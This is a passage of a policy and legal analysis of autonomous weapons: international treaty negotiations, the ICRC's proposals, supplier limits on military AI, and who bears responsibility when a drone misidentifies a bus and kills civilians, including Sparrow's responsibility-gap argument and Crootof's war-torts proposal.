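According to Jurist, Russia contends that existing international humanitarian law already governs autonomous technologies and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The argument has some force, because the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians applies to whoever uses a weapon, whatever software it runs, and an indiscriminate attack by a drone is as unlawful as one by artillery. But the existing rules don't specify how long a permission to fire may last, or whether anyone must look at the target again before the weapon strikes. Two lawyers could therefore apply them to the example of the drone and the bus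 and disagree about whether the commander had taken all feasible precautions.

The United States prefers non-binding norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Such norms are easier to revise as the technology changes, and a state can adopt them without waiting for its rivals. But a state can also abandon them without breaking a treaty, and a designer under military pressure has less reason to give up a useful function for a norm that an enemy ignores.

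Most participating governments think the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol at the November conference. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. Many supporters favour prohibiting weapons that lack human control or can't comply with the law, and regulating the rest.

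Any such treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones may differ only in whether their software permits area search, and an army can change that setting in minutes. Supporters can reply that the Convention's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspection system either. A ban can still influence what states buy and what manufacturers offer, even if it can't prevent secret violations.

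### The ICRC's two bans

The ICRC, which promotes the law of armed conflict, has made the proposals that are easiest to turn into design requirements. Since 2021 it has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would restrict all others.

The first ban would probably exclude weapons that keep learning after fielding. It is harder to apply to a fixed neural network, which can be fairly predictable in familiar scenes but unpredictable in new ones. The ban would therefore have to cover the conditions of use as well as the weapon. A designer could respond by making the software block attacks outside the terrain, season and viewing angles in which testers had measured its errors.

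To comply with the second ban, a designer would remove "person" from the classes the weapon may attack. The software should still recognise people, because the weapon needs to hold fire when they are near a target. Opponents of the ban can argue that an enemy soldier is a lawful target and that a precise drone may endanger fewer bystanders than a shell. But a soldier may be wounded or surrendering, and recognition software is weakest at judging this.

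For autonomous weapons it would not ban, the ICRC proposes limiting the duration, area and scale of their use, keeping them away from civilians, and requiring human supervision with time to intervene. It also suggests limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, which would include tanks but not ordinary trucks. This rule suits recognition software unusually well because it restricts the weapon to the classes whose labels are the best evidence of whether a target is lawful. It would also exclude many supply vehicles that an army would want to attack.

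### The negotiating text and the November outcome

The Convention's group of governmental experts has settled on a definition tied to loss of life and has also moved towards some of these limits. In 2023 it agreed that states should, when necessary, limit a system's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and train its operators. Its 2025 drafts also call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

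For a designer, these demands resemble those of the American directive. They all imply limits on time, area and target profile, but none gives figures. Requiring "control" rather than "judgment" could still make a difference. A commander who approves a nine-hour search has exercised judgment, but it is doubtful that the commander controls what the weapon does in the ninth hour. The qualifier "context-appropriate" weakens the requirement, because a state can argue that seven seconds to veto an attack is appropriate for missile defence, and then that some other weapon faces a similar emergency.

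The Convention's Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Delegates instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. They left the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished.

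The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay. Both reactions are reasonable, because the group now has to produce an instrument rather than just hold more discussions, but any state that dislikes the result can still block its adoption. Postponing the decision on whether the instrument will be legally binding also makes the drafting harder to interpret, because a government may accept strict wording in 2027 assuming it will never be binding.

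### China, Britain and Ukraine

China has proposed that the Convention's members ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Its 2022 working paper describes an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. The paper is usually read to mean that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned.

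China's ban on "unacceptable" weapons would cover very few weapons. A designer could avoid it by adding a stop command or by freezing the recognition model, which good engineering practice already favours. China's description of "acceptable" weapons is much stricter, since people must be able to suspend them at any time. A drone that continues its attack after losing its link doesn't meet that requirement, but it isn't "unacceptable" either if its model is fixed. Much of the current technology falls into neither category.

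Britain has no equivalent list. Its 2022 policy opposes AI-enabled weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle. Like the American directive, it allows that involvement to occur during design and planning, so it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. PYRAMID's authorisation components could support such a policy, but a programme would have to decide which attacks need fresh authorisation.

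Ukraine's reported ban on fully autonomous final targeting of people is narrower and easier to apply. It is close to the ICRC's second proposal, and it was set by a country at war. The talks about loosening it suggest that such a limit may be hard to keep when jamming makes it a military disadvantage.

### Limits set by suppliers

Companies that supply AI can also restrict its use in weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang reports that the Pentagon responded in February and March with "unprecedented coercive actions," including designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company challenged the designation in court.

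The White House's June memorandum then set a general policy that applies to every supplier, whatever happens in Anthropic's own case. Agencies must ensure that no company is able to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that missions depend on. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year.

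The memorandum's wording is broad enough that an agency might treat two different kinds of restriction as a capability to "prevent use". The first is a technical means of switching off a model, which could let a supplier disable it during a battle, perhaps without knowing what troops were using it for. The second is a contract that excludes autonomous weapons from the start, which carries much less of that risk because the military can plan around it.

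The case for letting suppliers limit how their models are used is that a company may know better than its customer where its model is unreliable. A model that writes good intelligence summaries may be poor at selecting targets, and its developer can refuse to support targeting until there is evidence that the model works for that purpose. The case against such limits is that decisions about lawful force belong to elected governments and their commanders. CSIS applies this reasoning to the software that coordinates drones. It thinks the military should own that software so that "CEO-level decisions" can't affect it.

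Limits set by suppliers are also a weak general safeguard. A company may not be able to see how a customer uses its model on a classified network, and its terms don't bind the other firms whose software is in the weapon. Modular architecture weakens these limits further, because an interface that lets the Air Force replace a faulty recognition module also lets it replace one whose supplier objects to a mission. A restriction can survive a change of supplier only if the government includes it in its own requirements for the weapon.

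## Who answers for an unlawful or mistaken strike

When an autonomous weapon kills civilians, investigators need to examine more than who fired the weapon. Various people chose the camera, trained the recognition model, set the target profile and approved the mission, some of them months before the attack. Each choice may have looked reasonable to the person who made it.

### Tracing one strike back

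Suppose an army sends a drone on a 30-minute search of a district for enemy troop carriers. The drone may attack any vehicle that its recognition model labels a troop carrier with a score above 0.9, unless the operator objects within eight seconds. It finds a bus, labels it a troop carrier with a score of 0.93, and sends the operator a tightly cropped image. Jamming delays the image by five seconds, leaving the operator three seconds to object. The operator is busy with another drone and doesn't object. The drone hits the bus and kills 14 passengers.

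The supplier had retrained the model a week earlier. The new version was more accurate on average, but it labelled 16 of 200 test images of buses as troop carriers with scores above 0.9, up from four for the old version.

| | Decision | What the people involved could foresee | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Buyers chose a camera that shows a bus as a few dozen pixels at attack range | Buses and troop carriers might look alike | Camera specification, original images |
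| Recognition model | Engineers retrained it on new images of military vehicles | More misread buses, as their own test showed | Model version, training images, results for each class |
| Target profile | Planners chose the class and the minimum score | Some false targets, but not how many | Mission file, log of changes to it |
| Authorisation | Headquarters made silence count as consent after eight seconds | A busy operator might not answer in time | Approved procedure, permission and its conditions |
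| Operator | Didn't object | Only what a cropped image shows in three seconds | Screen contents, timings, every input |
| Commander | Chose a district with a bus route, in daytime | About 12 buses would pass | Mission order, traffic information, legal advice |
| Integrator | Installed the new model after checking messages and timing | These checks couldn't reveal misread buses | Test plan and results |
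| Supplier | Advertised the average score and put the bus results in an annex | The army might read only the average | Release notes, contract, emails |
| Approving official | Released the update because the average had risen | A higher average can hide a worse class | Approval file, including which results the official opened |

Nobody in this chain knew how likely the mistake was. The supplier knew that the model would mistake about 8% of buses for troop carriers, and the commander knew that a dozen buses would pass. The army had both numbers in its files but no procedure for combining them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false target is 1 − 0.92^12, or about 63%, compared with 22% for the old model. Buses of the same make might share an error, which would lower both percentages.

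The approving official could probably have prevented the strike most easily, since reading the annex would have taken a few minutes. But if the approval form required only the average score, the people who wrote the form share the fault.

### What each kind of responsibility requires

All nine decisions helped to cause the deaths. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that causing harm isn't enough for individual legal responsibility, which also needs a link such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Other kinds of responsibility need different links:

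| Kind | Who can bear it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Anyone involved | Some control over the outcome, and knowledge the person had or should have had |
| Individual criminal liability | Anyone who carried out, ordered or assisted the attack | Usually intent or recklessness |
| Command responsibility | A superior | A subordinate's crime, effective control, knowledge or reason to know, and failure to prevent or punish it |
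| State responsibility | The state | A breach of international law by conduct that counts as the state's own |
| Supplier liability | The company | Under national law, usually a broken contract, carelessness or a defective product that caused the harm |

Moral blame reaches furthest. The official who skipped the annex may deserve some even if no court could convict.

Criminal liability is harder to establish. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) notes that people commit war crimes only if they act "willfully", which usually means with intent or recklessness. The ICRC's commentary on the Additional Protocols describes a reckless person as someone who isn't certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. Someone who never considered that the weapon might strike a bus was at most negligent, which may justify military discipline but not a war crimes conviction. The Rome Statute of the International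 Criminal Court sets a stricter default, requiring that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would occur in the ordinary course of events.

Nobody in the bus case meets either test, but someone could if the facts were slightly different. An operator who recognised the bus and deliberately let the attack proceed would have acted with intent. If the commander had known about the 63% risk and launched the drone anyway, a prosecutor could argue recklessness, but a 63% chance probably would not satisfy the Rome Statute's default standard.

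Command responsibility doesn't fill this gap, because it covers a superior who fails to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime. Software can't commit a crime, so if the operator didn't either, the commander had no crime to prevent or punish. The knowledge requirement is another obstacle. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a study of autonomous cyber weapons, discusses the Blaškić case, in which the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected a negligence standard and required that information giving notice of offences was actually available to the superior. The Rome Statute also covers military commanders who "should have known", which would give a prosecutor more room to argue, but general awareness that software makes mistakes still falls far short of notice of a crime.

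A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no individual is guilty. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs, including its army, counts as the state's own, so for this purpose it doesn't matter whether a soldier or a program selected the target. If a state gives drones to a militia, the militia's strikes are much harder to attribute to the state, because the test is then effective control. Malik and colleagues point out that in the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice found that even financing and equipping a group and selecting its targets did not amount to effective control.

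The state can therefore be responsible for the bus strike even if no individual committed a crime. The army had the bus results and the bus timetable, and could have compared them, moved the search to the night or given the operator more time. Its failure to do any of this arguably breached the duty to take all feasible precautions, whether or not any individual had accepted that a bus might be hit. The state would owe full reparation, which can include compensation and an acknowledgement of the breach.

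If the army had taken every feasible precaution and the drone had still hit the bus, the strike might have been lawful. Lawyers disagree about how far an honest and reasonable mistake excuses a state.

States must also prevent and suppress violations, as SIPRI researchers stress in a 2023 post on the ICRC's blog. Their SIPRI report, *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observes that everyone agrees humans must remain responsible but that the policy debate has paid little attention to how this would work in practice.

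A supplier's liability depends in large part on foreseeability. Blycha and colleagues explain that in negligence law the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but not the precise way it happens. A supplier therefore can't escape liability just because nobody predicted the particular mistake, since attacks on wrong targets are a well-known risk of recognition software. But military suppliers often have other defences. In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), the US Supreme Court protected contractors from design-defect claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The supplier of the bus model could argue that the annex was such a warning.

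Armies can also act without a court. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls administrative accountability an overlooked option. An inquiry could remove the official, suspend the supplier or change the approval form without proving that anyone committed a crime. This would probably do more to prevent another such strike than a failed prosecution, though the passengers' families may see it as the army protecting its own people.

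### Sparrow's argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem goes deeper than scattered knowledge. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft with advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There is no targeting error. The machine has its own reasons, such as a calculation that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument can be set out in five premises and a conclusion:

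1. A just war requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't fairly answer for the choices of a sufficiently autonomous weapon.
3. The commander who ordered its use can't either.
4. Nor can the machine.
5. There is nobody else who could.
6. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defends premise 1 by arguing that respect for the people killed requires, at minimum, that someone accept responsibility for their deaths. Killing them without this treats them "like vermin". There is also a practical reason for the premise, because prosecuting war crimes requires identifying who is responsible. He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, but he rejects weapons that typically cause deaths for which nobody is responsible.

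He gives two reasons for premise 2. First, if the manufacturer disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the people who used it anyway accepted that risk. Second, a system that learns from experience may make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Premise 3 applies the same reasoning to commanders, whose orders influence such a machine but don't determine what it does.

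Premise 4 depends on what punishment is. A court could have a robot dismantled, but Sparrow thinks this would be punishment only if the robot could suffer in a way that made people sympathize with it. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too immature to answer for what they do. In Sparrow's view, if an army decided that the commander answers for the machine, it would only move the injustice from the victims to the commander.

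Sparrow's argument is about machines that act for reasons of their own, but the drone that hit the bus had no such reasons. It misread an image. Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons resemble artillery, and that an officer who fires artillery remains responsible for shells that land off target. His argument is therefore much stronger against a possible future weapon than against current ones. Wood and colleagues make the general point that a criticism of one type of military AI doesn't always apply to another.

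### Replies to Sparrow

Armed forces usually deny premise 3. Commanders know that weapons sometimes fail, and they accept that risk when they use them. *Warfare* (2026), a short encyclopedia entry, adds that today's autonomous weapons are still tools, so the person who chose to switch one on may be a better candidate for blame than the tool. This is convincing for a commander who knew the risk, but the commander in the bus case didn't know about the 8% error rate and so couldn't have accepted it. Even an informed commander would answer for risking civilians' lives, which is a different wrong from killing them deliberately.

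Another reply is that designers, approvers and users share responsibility. This denies premises 2 and 5. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) rejects the assumption behind those premises, arguing that it is incoherent to say a machine makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. A shorter version, the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017), concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* instead denies premise 4, arguing that future military robots could themselves deserve blame.

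Shared responsibility fits the bus case well, since every decision in the table was a human one. But nine modest faults may not justify any serious penalty. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes four gaps that can result: no one to blame, no one who can explain the decision, no public explanation, and no one with enough awareness, ability or motivation to prevent the harm. Good records could close the second and third gaps in the bus case. The last gap seems the most serious, and an army has to close it before the strike by making someone responsible for comparing error rates with the civilian traffic in the search area.

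A third group of critics points out that the gap already exists for other complex weapons. Crootof cites "normal accident" theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, the Navy did not publicly punish anyone. These critics reject premise 1, at least as a strict condition, because it would require armies to give up many weapons that most people accept. They do not dispute premises 2 to 5. Sparrow could accept part of that result, since he criticises anti-personnel mines on the same grounds. The existing gap is also a poor reason to accept a larger one. If autonomy makes many more strikes possible, accidents for which nobody answers could become common. No public figures show whether this is happening.

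### Crootof's "war torts"

Crootof agrees with Sparrow that punishing individuals is sometimes unfair, but denies that the responsible party has to be an individual. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof defines war torts as serious violations of the law of war that make a state responsible, whether or not anyone is guilty of a crime. For autonomous weapons, she proposes strict liability, under which the state pays even if nobody was careless.

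Strict liability would help the bus passengers' families, who could hardly prove which of the nine decisions was careless. It would also give states a reason to use risky weapons less. Suppose search missions kill one civilian per 500 flights despite all reasonable care, and compensation is $1 million per death. Under a negligence rule, the state pays nothing, however often it flies. Strict liability adds an average of $2,000 to the cost of each flight.

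States already pay compensation in some cases. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air 655, without admitting fault. Crootof suspects that states resist moral blame more than payment, so a separate category for wrongs without guilt might make them more willing to accept responsibility.

It is less clear who would make states pay. The International Court of Justice can hear a case against a state only if that state consents, and when Crootof wrote, only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted its jurisdiction as generally compulsory. She suggests a special tribunal, with independent representatives who could sue on victims' behalf.

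The payments may also be too small to change what armies do. According to press figures that Crootof cites, the United States paid about $32 million between 2001 and early 2007 to injured civilians and the families of those killed in Afghanistan and Iraq, less than the price of one modern fighter jet. Money also does not replace punishment. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that personal accountability deters future crimes and gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned. Crootof doesn't dispute this where someone is guilty, and would keep criminal law for those cases.

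Crootof's 2016 proposal covers only violations of the law. *War Torts* (2022), her later article with the same main title, addresses the wider problem that nobody is liable for civilian harm that is unintended and lawful. If the army had taken every feasible precaution and still hit the bus, the families might have no legal claim.

### The records an inquiry needs

Whichever view of responsibility is right, it can't be applied without evidence, and the system's design determines how much evidence survives. An inquiry into the bus strike would need at least six records:

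| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the drone ran the retrained model |
| Sensor data | Whether a person could have recognised the bus |
| Scores | Whether the label met the 0.9 minimum, and how "bus" scored |
| Permissions | Who approved which targets, area and period, and the silence rule |
| Operator actions | Whether the operator opened the image or tried to object |
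| Link state | When the image arrived, and whether an objection could have reached the drone |

The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance for PYRAMID describes how software can keep such records. A component records data about its subject, such as an authorisation it received, and logs data about its own processing, such as an error. Each component has a retention strategy that sets what to keep, how often to sample it, when to start and stop recording, and how long to keep the data. Several components can start recording on a common trigger. In the bus case, the first "troop carrier" report could make the recognition, authorisation and communications components record the next minute in detail.

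Under the guidance, each programme should also log security-related events, including successful and failed authorisations and changes to configuration files. Each entry should record at least the "who, what, where and when". One purpose is non-repudiation, meaning that people can't credibly deny later that they gave a command.

Investigators could use these entries to identify the permission behind the attack, but not to explain why the model misclassified a bus as a troop carrier. For that, they would need to run the original image through an archived copy of the model and try to reproduce the error. PYRAMID lets each programme decide what to keep, so a weapon could comply with the architecture and still store too little data for this test.

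Differences between clocks also matter. If the drone's clock and the control station's differ by four seconds, an image that seems to have arrived after five seconds may really have arrived after one or nine. The operator would have had seven seconds to object in the first case and none in the second.

### Destroyed drones and secret files

Much of the evidence can survive the loss of the drone. The army can save the model version and mission file before launch, and the control station can record the permission, the operator's actions, the state of the link and every image that arrives. Only the unsent images and scores have no copy outside the drone. The guidance mentions crash-survivable memory, like an airliner's black box, which seems practical for a large reusable aircraft but not for a small drone built to explode.

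A drone that an enemy might capture has to erase its data quickly, so the guidance recommends that no other component be able to block an erase order. It also warns that erasure wipes everything in the storage it covers, so designers have to keep the logs they need somewhere separate. As a compromise, the drone can erase only its encryption keys. A captor then can't read the memory, but investigators who recover the drone can if they have a copy of the keys.

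Even complete records are of little use to the public if the army keeps them secret. Malik and colleagues point out that a state could establish internally who authorised an operation without telling its own public. They propose that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising the deployment of an autonomous cyber weapon. The committee could then question the reviewers in closed session. They compared oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today.

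Notice of every flight would be impractical for drones that an army launches by the hundred, but notice of each new weapon type, major model update and strike with suspected civilian deaths would be more manageable. Supplier secrecy needs to be addressed earlier, in the contract, because an army that hasn't secured the right to inspect training images and test results may be unable to get them after a strike.

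### Why the nearest operator absorbs the blame

The operator is the easiest person to blame for the bus strike because they had a chance to stop it and did not. The researcher M. C. Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone". The person in it absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

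Crootof draws on Elish's work to describe the 2009 crash of Air France 447, which killed 228 people. The stall alarm went silent when the stall became too severe for its settings. When the pilot took the right action, the alarm started again, which suggested the action was wrong. Calling the accident "pilot error" would be accurate but very incomplete.

Rules that require a person in the loop can make this worse. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns that they may encourage rubber-stamping and shift responsibility from designers and institutions to frontline staff. In the bus case, headquarters could say that a human supervised the attack, even though it had given that person a delayed image, a second drone to watch and a rule that treated silence as approval.

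One fair test is to show other trained operators the same screen, with the same delay and workload. If 17 out of 20 also let the attack proceed, a different operator probably wouldn't have saved the bus, and the inquiry should concentrate on the design and the procedure. If 18 object in time, the inquiry should look more closely at the operator's own conduct. The volunteers will know they are being tested and may be more alert than usual, so the comparison will tend to make the real operator look worse.

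The records can also skew an inquiry toward the operator's actions. Software logs the time of every button press to the millisecond, but the decision to treat eight seconds of silence as consent may be recorded only in the minutes of a meeting. Reed notes in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* that accountability problems arise throughout a weapon's life cycle. Armies could reduce this imbalance by requiring a named person, a date and written reasons for every model update, minimum score and default setting.
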